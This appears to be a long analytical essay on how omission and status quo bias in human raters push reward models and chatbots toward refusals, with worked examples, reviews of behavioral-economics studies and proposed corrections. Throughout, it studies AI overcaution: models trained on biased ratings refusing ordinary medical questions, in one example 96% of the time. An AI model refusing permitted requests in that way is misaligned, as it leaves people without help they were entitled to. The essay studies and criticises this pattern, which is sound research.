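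The team may have a good explanation, and giving one is enough to pass the test, which only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord discuss several explanations for human traits, including that evolution has already tuned the trait, that making the change has drawbacks of its own, and that change is risky. A developer might have measured the harm at several refusal rates and picked the best one, or might know that retraining tends to break other behavior. Other people can check such explanations.

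The test is also limited to judgements about overall consequences, so it doesn't apply to someone who opposes a change because of how it would come about. It needs a quantity that can go up or down, such as a refusal rate, so it can't be used on a single decision about an injured deer.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. Suppose a model answers 80% of medical questions. A fault in a safety filter is about to reduce this to 70%, so the developer keeps it at 80% by retraining the model to be more forthcoming. A year later, an engineer repairs the filter, and the rate will rise to 90% unless the developer undoes the retraining. If the developer would rather keep the retraining, that suggests 90% was already better than 80%, and that the developer should have retrained the model even without the fault.

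Omission bias can spoil this second test. Undoing the retraining is an action, so a developer who dislikes acting might leave it in place without believing that 90% is better. To rule that out, we could ask the developer to imagine that the retraining will expire unless somebody renews it. A developer who thinks 90% is better would renew it.

### Why comparisons alone cannot settle the matter

More ratings won't separate the bias from the value. Suppose raters value each response at r(y) and, out of bias, add b to any refusal. Now pick any number c and describe the same raters differently:

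r_c(y) = r(y) + c if y is a refusal, and r(y) otherwise

b_c = b − c

The two changes cancel, so both descriptions predict the same probability for every comparison. If c = 0, the whole preference for refusals is bias, if c = b, the raters are unbiased and value refusals more, and any c in between gives a mixture. A true reward r with bias b therefore fits the data exactly as well as an unbiased reward of r + b, however many comparisons the developer collects.

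Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any behavior and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behavior. A rater who always picks refusals might want refusals and choose well, want nothing in particular and follow a habit, or want answers and choose the wrong response every time.

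Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't rule out the last possibility, absurd as it sounds, by preferring simpler explanations. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, the perverse rater is barely more complicated than the rational one, since the program only has to reverse the sign of both the reward and the choice. A realistic account, in which people want many things and make particular kinds of mistakes, is probably more complicated than either. Observers therefore have to add assumptions about what people want, or about how they go wrong, that they can't infer from the behavior alone.

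The Bradley–Terry formula already includes one, which is that raters tend to choose what they value more. That excludes the perverse rater but leaves c undetermined. A developer could fix c in several ways, each with a further assumption:

- Measure value separately, for example by having clinicians track whether people were better off after an answer or a refusal. This assumes that health outcomes are all that matters in those cases.
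- Keep the outcomes fixed and change the default, as mirrored frames do. This measures b if the default doesn't change how much people value the outcomes. But someone who believes in the doing/allowing distinction can accept the measurement and still deny that b is an error.
- Show raters their own conflicting judgements and ask which they want to keep. This assumes that people's considered judgements are a better guide to their values than their first ones. Many of the students who blamed the tennis player more for recommending the dressing gave a reason for it, so they might well stand by their ratings.

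In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that choosing a correction for a bias is always a value judgement. They describe a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias toward inaction would stay on course, but neither option is neutral. They suggest that developers could keep the biases that work well in practice, though someone would then have to decide what counts as working well.

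This is a good argument against removing every bias automatically, but it doesn't justify leaving them all in place, since that is a choice too. Dentella and colleagues are less convincing when they extend their reasoning to the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. A developer who corrects that tendency does have to choose which advice the model should give, but it's hard to think of any value served by advice that changes with the wording of the question.

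### Consistent ratings can still be biased

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference. They searched the PRISM dataset for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 57% reflected no real opinion and another 32% reflected preferences made up on the spot. These percentages don't show how common such ratings are, because the researchers started from conflicting scores.

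Their results about harm come from another dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). An AI system wrote the requests at different intended levels of harm, and 64% came from the middle of the range, so disagreement should be more common than it is for everyday requests. People rated the requests without seeing an answer or a refusal.

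Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures come from PluriHarms. In the detailed results, however, the 13.2 points is the gap in average rating between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would move the average by only about 6.6 points.

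To reach a verdict on each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 changes, or 18.7% of 150, which may be the source of the published figure.

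The more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating. The direction of this correlation matters more here than its exact size, because keeping only the more consistent raters would raise the harm ratings, and a model trained on the results would probably refuse more.

The stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme and compared the spread of a rater's scores within each theme with the spread in random groups of requests. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. By this measure, a rater who gives every request about weapons a 90 looks more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about medieval swords and 95 to a request for bomb instructions, even though a good chatbot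 needs to distinguish between those two requests. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from raters who condemn whole topics.

The researchers' comparison of reworded requests is a better test of stability. For three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. However, the 18.6% and 13.2-point figures come from the spread within themes, not from this test.

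Even a perfect measure of consistency wouldn't detect a steady bias. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people give the same rating when an item comes back later, in different words or in a different order, and whether they treat related items alike. A rater who always adds 0.4 to the value of a refusal could pass all of these checks. The researchers acknowledge a similar gap, since the checks can't detect raters who each apply a criterion consistently but interpret it differently from one another. For example, a rater might always take "harmful" to mean harm caused by answering and never consider harm caused by refusing, which the PluriHarms scale gave people no way to record.

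Li and colleagues also found that harm ratings were higher for direct dangers, such as self-harm and crime, than for psychological and social harms. The harm from a refusal is often indirect, so raters might give it too little weight even if a developer asked them to consider it.

Filtering for consistency could even strengthen a bias. Suppose 100 raters compare a refusal with an equally good answer. Sixty prefer refusals and choose the refusal every time. The other 40 have no preference and choose at random, so the refusal wins about 80 votes. If the developer keeps repeating the comparison and removes everyone whose choice changes, most of the unbiased raters will be removed, and the refusal's share will approach 100%.

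## Elicitation designs from behavioral economics

Consistency checks miss a bias that raters apply consistently, but a developer can look for one by changing the rating task. Economists and psychologists have long varied what happens when people do nothing, whether people see their options together or separately, and whether they answer with a choice or a number. Some of these changes would remove a distortion from the ratings, while others would only measure it.

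### Requiring a choice

Active choice removes the default and makes everyone state a preference. The best-known evidence comes from a large American financial company that used it unintentionally. Until November 1997, the company had new employees return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k) retirement savings plan. It then moved enrollment to a phone line, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues compared 2,231 employees hired under the old system with 2,349 hired under the new one. After three months, 69% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 41% of the second. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%.

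The company didn't assign people to the two systems at random, and it changed other features of the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the form's true effect was larger. Employees who turned the plan down on the form had to wait until January for another chance, which may have hurried some of them into enrolling. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because it would then have closed within a year, and the groups were still 17 points apart after two. The deadline also doesn't seem to have made people careless, since savings rates varied slightly less among the employees who had to choose, after adjusting for pay, age, sex and marital status.

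Raters who compare two answers already make an active choice. Defaults arise when the software fills in a label in advance, or when an answer will go to the user unless a reviewer blocks it. A developer could remove both defaults by leaving the form blank and requiring a click, but a rater who thinks the model should refuse whenever there is any risk would still choose refusals.

Active choice also makes people decide things they may know little about. Carroll and colleagues find that it works best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate, while a default is better when the person choosing knows less than the person who sets it. A rater with no medical training who has to choose between two doses is in that position. Wang and colleagues tried something similar on AI feedback by leaving out the tie button, and the results were mixed. For medical questions, it would probably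 be better to keep an "I can't judge this" button and count how often raters press it.

### Randomizing the default

To measure how strongly a default affects raters, a developer needs to run the task with the default set each way. The original evidence again comes from pension plans. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) describes three companies where more than 85% of employees took part in the savings plan when the company enrolled them automatically. Without automatic enrollment, 26% to 43% had joined after six months.

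Now suppose that raters review a model's answers to questions about medicines before users see them. For a random half of the answers, nothing is sent unless the rater approves it, and raters withhold 70%. For the other half, the answer is sent unless the rater blocks it, and raters withhold 50%. Let v be the log odds of withholding an answer when there is no default, and assume that each default shifts the log odds by the same amount, d, in its own direction. Then

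logit(0.70) = v + d

logit(0.50) = v − d

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the inverse of σ. The left-hand sides are about 0.85 and 0, so v and d are both about 0.42. Without a default, raters would withhold σ(0.42), or about 60% of answers. With 200 independent decisions in each condition, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.1, and the 95% interval for the default-free rate runs from roughly 55% to 65%.

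The assumption that both defaults have equal pull could be wrong. Raters might take "this will be sent" as a sign that the developer trusts the answer, but infer nothing from the other default. Adding a third group with no default would test this. If that group withheld 68%, the pull would be only 0.09 for the default of withholding and 0.75 for the default of sending.

Another model fits the same two percentages. Raters may leave the default in place without making a decision in a fifth of cases, then withhold in 62.5% of the rest. That gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 70% when withholding is the default and 0.8 × 0.625 = 50% when it isn't. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations for status quo bias have the same form. This model barely changes the estimated default-free rate, but it changes the remedy, because a developer should discard the cases in which raters made no decision instead of adjusting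 them.

If we assume that 85% of employees join a pension plan under automatic enrollment, the first model predicts that 59–67% would join with no default, and the second predicts 63–74%. Carroll and colleagues found that 69% joined when employees had to choose. They studied a different company at a different point after hiring, so this is only a rough check, but both predictions are close.

This experiment isolates the rater's own default effect. The model's answers are the same in both conditions, and only the consequence of the rater's inaction differs. Part of d may come from raters feeling more responsible for a bad answer they approved than for one they failed to block, which would be omission bias about their own conduct. The experiment can't show whether raters judge the model's acts more harshly than its omissions. v can't show this either, because some answers deserve to be withheld.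 None of the studies discussed here randomized the default in this way for chatbot answers. Beck and colleagues' experiment with preset labels came close, but everyone in it saw a preset figure.

### Mirrored tasks for raters

A test for omission bias about the model's behavior must change what happens if the model does nothing, while keeping the rater's task the same. Lee and colleagues did this with dilemmas posed to models. A version for raters could use an AI agent that manages a clinic's messages.

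Suppose the agent controls a job that would text 1,000 patients a corrected dose. Ten of them would get a wrong dose because their records are out of date. If the job doesn't run, ten other patients will stay on a wrong dose that the text would have corrected. The injuries would be equally serious either way. In one version, the job runs only if the agent starts it. In the other, it runs at noon unless the agent cancels it.

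| Version | The job runs | The job doesn't run |
|---|---|---|
| Not scheduled | Agent starts it | Agent leaves it alone |
| Scheduled | Agent lets it run | Agent cancels it |

Raters see both transcripts from one row of the table, in random order, and must choose the agent that behaved better. Let u be their preference for the job not running and m their preference for an agent that does nothing, both in log odds. The log odds of preferring the transcript in which the job doesn't run are u + m in the unscheduled version and u − m in the scheduled one. If 65% prefer it in the unscheduled version and 45% in the scheduled version, u is about 0.21 and m about 0.41. If they had no preference between the outcomes, these raters would favor inaction about 60–40, the same split as in the earlier example of raters who favor refusals.

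Status quo bias would show up in u, because patients keep their current dose whenever the job doesn't run, whether or not the agent had to act. The design therefore separates status quo bias from omission bias, as Ritov and Baron did with their subjects.

A scheduled job suggests that somebody wanted it to run, so the instructions should say that the software schedules half of all jobs at random. The agent needs explicit permission to start and cancel jobs, and each action should take one command. It should describe the two risks in the same words in every transcript, or raters may reward the better explanation. Each rater should see only one version at first, because someone who sees both might give matching answers to look consistent. The developer could then show raters the other version and ask whether they want to change their answer.

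The same design can separate a preference for inaction from a preference for refusals. Suppose the agent has drafted a reply about a missed dose. In one version, the reply goes out only if the agent sends it, and in the other, it goes out at noon unless the agent withdraws it. Raters who favor inaction will want the agent to leave the reply unsent in the first version and let it go out in the second. Raters who think a chatbot shouldn't give medical advice will want it held back in both, even though the agent must act to stop it in the second. An ordinary comparison between an answer and a refusal would not distinguish the two groups.

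A positive m could still come from a belief in the doing/allowing distinction. To check, the developer could write another pair of versions in which the same ten patients are at risk whether or not the job runs. Quinn's defense of the distinction gives little reason to prefer inaction in that case, so if m stayed at 0.41, that defense would explain little of it.

Small biases take many ratings to detect. With shares near 50%, distinguishing an m of 0.1 from zero requires a standard error of about 0.05, or about 800 independent ratings of each version. This is a lot for one scenario but very little compared with a training set of several hundred thousand comparisons.

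### Judging answers together or separately

People sometimes reverse their preferences when they judge options one at a time. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Those who saw only the smaller one offered about $24, while those who saw only the larger one offered about $20. The $4 gap alone could be due to chance, but the preference reversal was highly significant.

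Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. In a second experiment, 112 students set salaries for programmers who differed in their grades and in how many programs they had written in the computer language KY. The students said they had a much better idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant. When they judged one candidate at a time, they offered more to the one with better grades, but when they saw both, they tended to offer more to the one with more experience. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many studies with similar reversals.

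Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes above a set with 31 intact dishes and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. Raters who see one answer at a time might similarly score a medical answer with 31 useful facts and one obvious mistake below a shorter answer with no mistakes. If they compared the two side by side, they could see how much the shorter answer leaves out.

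For refusals, the hypothesis doesn't make a clear prediction. A rater who sees an answer beside a refusal can see what help the refusal withholds, which should favor the answer. But a refusal contains no errors, so the comparison could also draw attention to the answer's mistakes. The rater still doesn't see what happens to somebody who gets no help. Changing the format is also unlikely to remove omission bias, because Jamison and colleagues found it in people who had read only one ending of each story.

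*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats for feedback on AI answers. Some people scored single answers from 1 to 7, and people independently compared pairs of the same answers. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparisons in 59.4% of 500 pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs.

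Much of this may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side declared a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and the comparisons match about 63% of the time, so the change of format may have added little disagreement. The paper's explanations of the reversals also conflict. Its abstract suggests that people favored dense answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing, but in a worked example the denser answer won the comparison and got the lower score.

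There is better evidence that the feedback format affects how good a trained model looks. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much a model has improved.

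Comparing answers side by side isn't necessarily more reliable than rating them one at a time. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either method is reliable. A user normally sees only one answer, so a difference that matters only in a side-by-side comparison may not matter to the user.

### Stating the consequences of refusing

A developer could show the likely consequences of both responses on the rating screen. For a question about a missed dose, the screen might show that 2 in 1,000 people who follow the answer would be harmed, and that 5 in 1,000 people who receive a refusal would be harmed because they had to guess. Hsee's experiments suggest showing both figures, because "2 in 1,000" is hard to judge alone.

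The closest test is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle earned points for collecting coins and reaching its destination, and lost a point for each move. Participants had already learned these rules. One group saw each route's total points, a second saw its regret (how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best available ones), and a control group saw neither. Each group had around 40 people. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw them, choices shifted significantly toward the routes those numbers favored.

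Raters seem to use information about consequences when they have it. But they also followed whichever measure the designers displayed, even though the two measures sometimes favor different routes. The researchers knew the correct figures in the grid game, whereas a developer has to estimate the harm from refusing a medical question. If that estimate is too high, the raters' choices will repeat the error while appearing to be independent evidence for the estimate.

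Telling raters the consequences would correct their ignorance about refusals, but probably not omission bias. The subjects in Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiment knew both death rates and still preferred not to vaccinate. A developer could distinguish ignorance from omission bias by randomly varying the figures shown to raters. If raters responded only to the figure for answers, more information wouldn't help. If they responded to both figures but needed two injuries from refusing to outweigh one from answering, that ratio would measure their bias.

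### Asking how much worse an answer must be

We can also ask raters for that ratio directly. Suppose a refusal leaves 10 in 1,000 people harmed. We ask the rater how many people in 1,000 an answer would have to harm before they preferred the refusal. Someone who counts all harm equally would say 10, while someone who says 5 gives harm from answering twice the weight of harm from refusing. Ritov and Baron asked essentially this question about vaccines. The question measures omission bias but doesn't reduce it, and raters have to understand small probabilities to answer it.

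Asking raters for a threshold might also give different results from asking them to compare two responses. Hsee describes research on "matching" tasks, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. People give the most prominent feature more weight when they choose than when they match. If safety is a refusal's most prominent feature, the same rater might choose the refusal in a comparison but name a threshold that favors the answer. The developer would then have to decide which result to trust.

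In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labelers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, using more than 25,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The aim was to measure how much each improvement matters, which can't be determined from wins and losses alone. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry formula would give these improvements about the same value.

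Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method that uses only pairwise comparisons of answers can always find the model people like best. Two developers might agree about every pair of answers but disagree about which prompts matter more. If one model is better at medical questions and another at poems, the developers could then prefer different models.

The stated sums contained useful information. In one test, labelers chose which they preferred overall of two models that differed on three prompts. A method that used the sums picked the same model as the labeler in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for direct preference optimization, which used only wins and losses. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method. Both versions favored the preferred answer in about 51% of held-out pairs. The version trained on the sums did slightly better when the answers differed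 in substance (47% against 45%) and worse when they differed in style (56% against 67%). It also won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on a standard benchmark, up from 3.8%.

These tests weren't about refusals, and no money changed hands, so labelers could name any sum without paying it. The method also wouldn't remove omission bias, because a labeler with that bias would offer more for refusals. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's sums by their standard deviation so that labelers who name larger sums don't count for more. That changes the scale of the sums but doesn't remove a consistent bias toward refusals.

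Still, the sums could show whether a preference for refusals is weak and widespread or strong and rare. If raters choose a refusal in 60% of close pairs but would pay almost nothing for it, a developer has less reason to let the preference shape a model's behavior. The labelers also said the question added only roughly 6–10% to the time each pair took. If an ordinary comparison took two minutes, the question would add 50 to 83 hours over 25,000 pairs.

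### Paying for considered judgement

Raters who work quickly may leave a default in place or pick the response that takes less time to check. Paying them to think harder may not fix this. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants, and it made no meaningful difference. Few people could expect to win it, so a bonus for each correct label might have worked better.

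But inconsistent ratings may come less from inattention than from raters having no settled opinion, and more effort can't produce one. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people gave inconsistent ratings even when they passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. They also found, in a small survey, that about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content when the wording changed slightly.

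Deciding what to reward is also hard. Beck and colleagues knew which emissions figures were wrong, but nobody has a list of correct answers for pairs in which a refusal and an answer do about equal harm. Paying raters for agreeing with one another would be worse than paying nothing extra. A rater who expects 60% of the others to choose the refusal would earn the most by choosing it every time, even when the answer seems better. If enough raters thought this way, a 60–40 preference would become nearly unanimous.

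A developer could instead pay by the hour and drop quotas, which would give raters time without telling them what to conclude. White and colleagues found that defaults had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide. Extra time might reduce omission bias less, since many students in Spranca and colleagues' experiments wrote out reasons for it. Raters who know what their work is for may also judge differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they believed they were training an AI system and wanted it to learn certain norms. These raters may think carefully about what a model should learn rather than which answer is better.

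### Training raters and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two methods that don't require the designer to know the right answer in each case. In one experiment, they taught participants to calculate either the points total or regret and let them practice with feedback. With ten people in each group, training moved choices significantly toward the measure participants had learned. But closer agreement with a measure didn't always produce a better reward function. The reward function learned from people trained on points totals performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to a technical problem with learning from totals.

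Training transferred only partly to a new game with different scoring. People trained on points totals still followed them, while those trained on regret matched it no better than untrained people did. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret takes more work to calculate and the people trained on it reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people also matched regret fairly well already, so there was less room for improvement.

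In the other experiment, only the question differed between groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes made choices follow points totals slightly but significantly more. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. These groups had nine people each. In a later version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to move people toward one measure had no significant effect on that measure but moved them toward another. A developer who rewrites a question about refusals should therefore test the effect of the new wording instead of assuming that raters read it as intended.

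These were small studies of a grid game, but similar changes would be easy to make to chatbot ratings. A developer could ask "Which response would leave people who ask this better off?" instead of "Which response is better?", or train raters to think about a person who gets no answer. Raters may, however, learn to repeat the designer's opinion. If a training course tells them that most refusals are needless, they will choose fewer refusals, and their ratings will reflect what the course told them instead of their own judgment.

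Mirrored tasks can check for this. Training that only reduces omission bias should bring m closer to zero and leave u unchanged, because raters would stop caring whether the agent had to act but would still weigh the outcomes as before. If u also moves, the training has changed which outcome raters prefer. That might be justified, for example if raters had misunderstood a medical risk, but the developer should be able to explain why.

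Longer instructions, extra questions and repeated items also tire people, and tired raters may judge differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items instead of checking everything, though nobody knows how small the subset can be. In 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed a framework for auditing how strain affects ratings, but it includes no data from raters. If strain matters, they expect preferences to drift during a shift and after a run of distressing prompts. They also predict that strained raters will favor emotional support over stock refusals for prompts on the borderline between the two, so fatigue wouldn't necessarily make a model refuse more.

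Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit gives a model 200 prompts, on subjects from grief to ordinary factual questions, and measures features such as how soon it offers reassurance and how often it refuses. The planned pilot would compare three stages in the training of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model, so the pilot can test the measurements but can't show what strain does to people. To study that, they propose comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because it could distress people who have been through trauma. Without adding any stress, a developer could place a few mirrored tasks at random times in ordinary shifts and check whether m grows as the day goes on.

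## Corrections in the reward model and in written rules

Collecting several hundred thousand comparisons again with better questions would be expensive. A developer who already has them could instead correct for bias while training the reward model, or use written rules to determine when the model should refuse.

### The constant for "no change"

Economists who run surveys about environmental policy or health care have long had to deal with people who tick "no change". A typical survey offers two plans for cleaning up a river and a third option that leaves the river alone and costs nothing. The analyst gives each option a value:

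v = w × (miles of clean water) − c × (yearly cost) + b × (1 for "no change", 0 otherwise)

The analyst also assumes that people choose higher-valued options more often, following a logistic rule like the one in the Bradley–Terry formula. The alternative-specific constant b is positive if people choose "no change" more often than mileage and cost can explain.

Survey designers vary the mileage and the cost from question to question so that the analyst can estimate all three numbers. Choices between the two clean-up plans depend only on w and c, so the analyst can estimate those two from them. The formula then predicts how often people would choose "no change" if b were zero, and b accounts for the gap between that prediction and what they actually choose. Suppose the mileage and cost make one plan better than doing nothing by 0.4. If b were zero, people would choose "no change" over that plan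 40% of the time. If they choose it 55% of the time, b is 0.6. If $20 a year also lowers a plan's value by 0.6, people are treating "no change" as if it came with an extra $20 a year.

The constant doesn't show why they do this. Some people may dislike change, while others may doubt that the government will deliver the plan, object to paying for somebody else's pollution, or be tired of the questions. The analyst still has to decide whether to include b when valuing the plan. The plan is worse than doing nothing by 0.2 if b is included, and better by 0.4 if it isn't.

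### Fitting a refusal constant and removing it

The same idea carries over to a reward model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b(R_A − R_B))

R is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The developer fits r and b together, then trains the policy on r alone. Kireyev and Vitorino used Arena votes to fit a choice model that allows for refusals, though they did so to find moderation policies that balance safety against market concentration.

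In the river survey, the value can depend only on the mileage, the cost and b. A reward model is a large neural network that can detect refusals without b, so r can absorb any part of b, and the comparisons can't determine how much belongs in each. One solution is to restrict r to listed features, such as accuracy, completeness and estimated risk, but b would then include the effect of everything missing from the list. Another is to measure b separately, perhaps with mirrored tasks, and hold it fixed while fitting r. This assumes raters favor refusals as much as they favor an agent's inaction, which nobody has checked.

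A wrong constant can do a lot of damage. Suppose raters add 0.6 to a refusal when people ask about their own medicines, purely because of omission bias. They add 0.2 when an answer could help someone hurt other people, which is justified because r leaves out part of the danger. If the data contain equal numbers of both kinds of pair, a single constant fitted to both is about 0.4. The table shows refusal rates for a model that initially refuses 5% of the time, with a KL coefficient β of 0.1 and responses that are otherwise equally good.

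| Type of question | No correction | Subtract 0.4 from every refusal | Remove only the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own medicines | 96% | 28% | 5% |
| Could hurt others | 28% | 0.7% | 28% |

In close cases, where it is hardest to know which refusals were right, subtracting the average leaves many needless refusals and removes nearly all of the justified ones. It has less effect when the danger is clear. If refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent deserves 3 points more than complying, subtracting 0.4 from that difference hardly matters.

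Separate constants for each type of question would solve the problem in this example, but only because we know which preference was a mistake. A real developer would see two positive constants and have to decide how much of each to remove.

### Raters who differ from one another

Raters also vary. Some are careless, and some favor refusals more than others do. A developer can give each rater i a separate rationality parameter and a separate constant:

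P(A chosen over B) = σ(κ_i(r(A) − r(B)) + b_i(R_A − R_B))

Researchers have mostly worked on the first of these. Horter and colleagues review earlier models in which κ depends on the rater's expertise, the type of feedback, or signs of difficulty such as how long the rater took. These models reduce the influence of raters who choose almost at random but, like consistency checks, miss a rater who reliably adds 0.4 to every refusal.

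The constants b_i only partly address that case. Suppose the best fit gives three raters constants of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Constants of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 would fit equally well if r gave every refusal 0.4 more. The developer learns how far apart the raters are but not which of them, if any, is unbiased. If the developer trusted one group's judgement, such as that of clinicians who have followed up what happened to patients, setting that group's constant to zero would determine the others.

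### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues let κ vary with each choice instead of each rater. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

κ = logistic(k(θ − D))

When D equals the threshold θ, κ is 0.5. The number k determines how sharply κ falls as D rises. For their larger dataset, the researchers set θ to 0.4 and k to 30, so a choice with D = 0.3 gets a κ of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. At those settings, the method nearly deletes suspect choices.

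Suppose 75% of raters choose a biased answer and 25% choose an unbiased one, and the judge assigns a κ of 0.2 to the biased choices and 0.9 to the unbiased ones. During training, each choice pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's. When the two scores are equal, the push is proportional to κ, so the biased answer gets a total push of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and the unbiased answer gets 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The reward model therefore starts to favor the unbiased answer, although most raters chose the biased one.

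If training continues until the pushes balance, the unbiased answer ends up about 0.66 ahead. With κ = 1 for every choice, the biased answer would end up 1.1 ahead. Even with these weights, the biased answer ends up ahead if it has more than 4.5 times as many votes. Lowering κ equally for every choice doesn't help, because the biased choices still outnumber the others by three to one.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The smaller set has 205 questions about eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger is Malberg and colleagues' collection of 30,000 tests, minus those on stereotyping. For each question, Horter and colleagues paired a correct answer with a biased one, then simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of the comparisons. They then trained a reward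 model and a policy based on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The table gives the share of correct answers on the larger set, where Mistral-7B scored 42.4% before this training.

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | κ = 1 for every choice | κ set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random | 49.3% | 83.7% |

The drop to 1.8% shows how a preference can grow during training. The researchers used a KL coefficient of 0.04. At that strength, a reward advantage of 1.1 multiplies the odds of the biased answer by hundreds of billions, so the policy gives that answer almost every time, even though the labels favored it only three to one.

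On the smaller set, the corrected model got 49.2% right, compared with about 10% for ordinary training. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but this gain was not significant with only 21 test questions. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on the larger set. The correction did not significantly change Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness.

The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On the larger set, the correct answer rate was more than 80 points higher than with ordinary training for each of the 21 biases that the judge identified in over 85% of pairs. For the four biases on which the judge was little better than chance, the rate was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. They then added random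 noise to the judge's scores and calculated that the new weights would still do more good than harm with a judge only 57% accurate, but they didn't retrain the models to confirm this.

The judge must assess the choice as well as the question. When the researchers based κ only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, accuracy on the smaller set fell back to 9.4%, because biased and unbiased choices on the same question got similar weights and the majority choice prevailed.

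### Would this work for omission bias?

None of these results comes from biased human raters, and neither dataset tests omission bias. Only the larger one tests status quo bias, and the 20 models that Malberg and colleagues evaluated in 2024 strongly preferred change to the current state on average. Those tests concern business decisions by managers, so they provide little evidence about medical advice or refusals, but they are evidence against the idea that language models generally favor the status quo.

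Multiple-choice questions also have right answers, whereas the refusals of most interest are about as good as the alternative. Suppose raters choose the refusal in 60% of such pairs, and a judge who suspects omission bias gives those choices a κ of 0.2 and the rest 0.9. The two responses deserve equal scores, but the reward model would score the answer about 1.6 points higher. That error is much larger than the original 0.4 and in the opposite direction. To make the scores equal, the judge would have to give choices of the refusal two-thirds of the weight of the others. To work that out, the judge would need to know how often unbiased raters would choose each response, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

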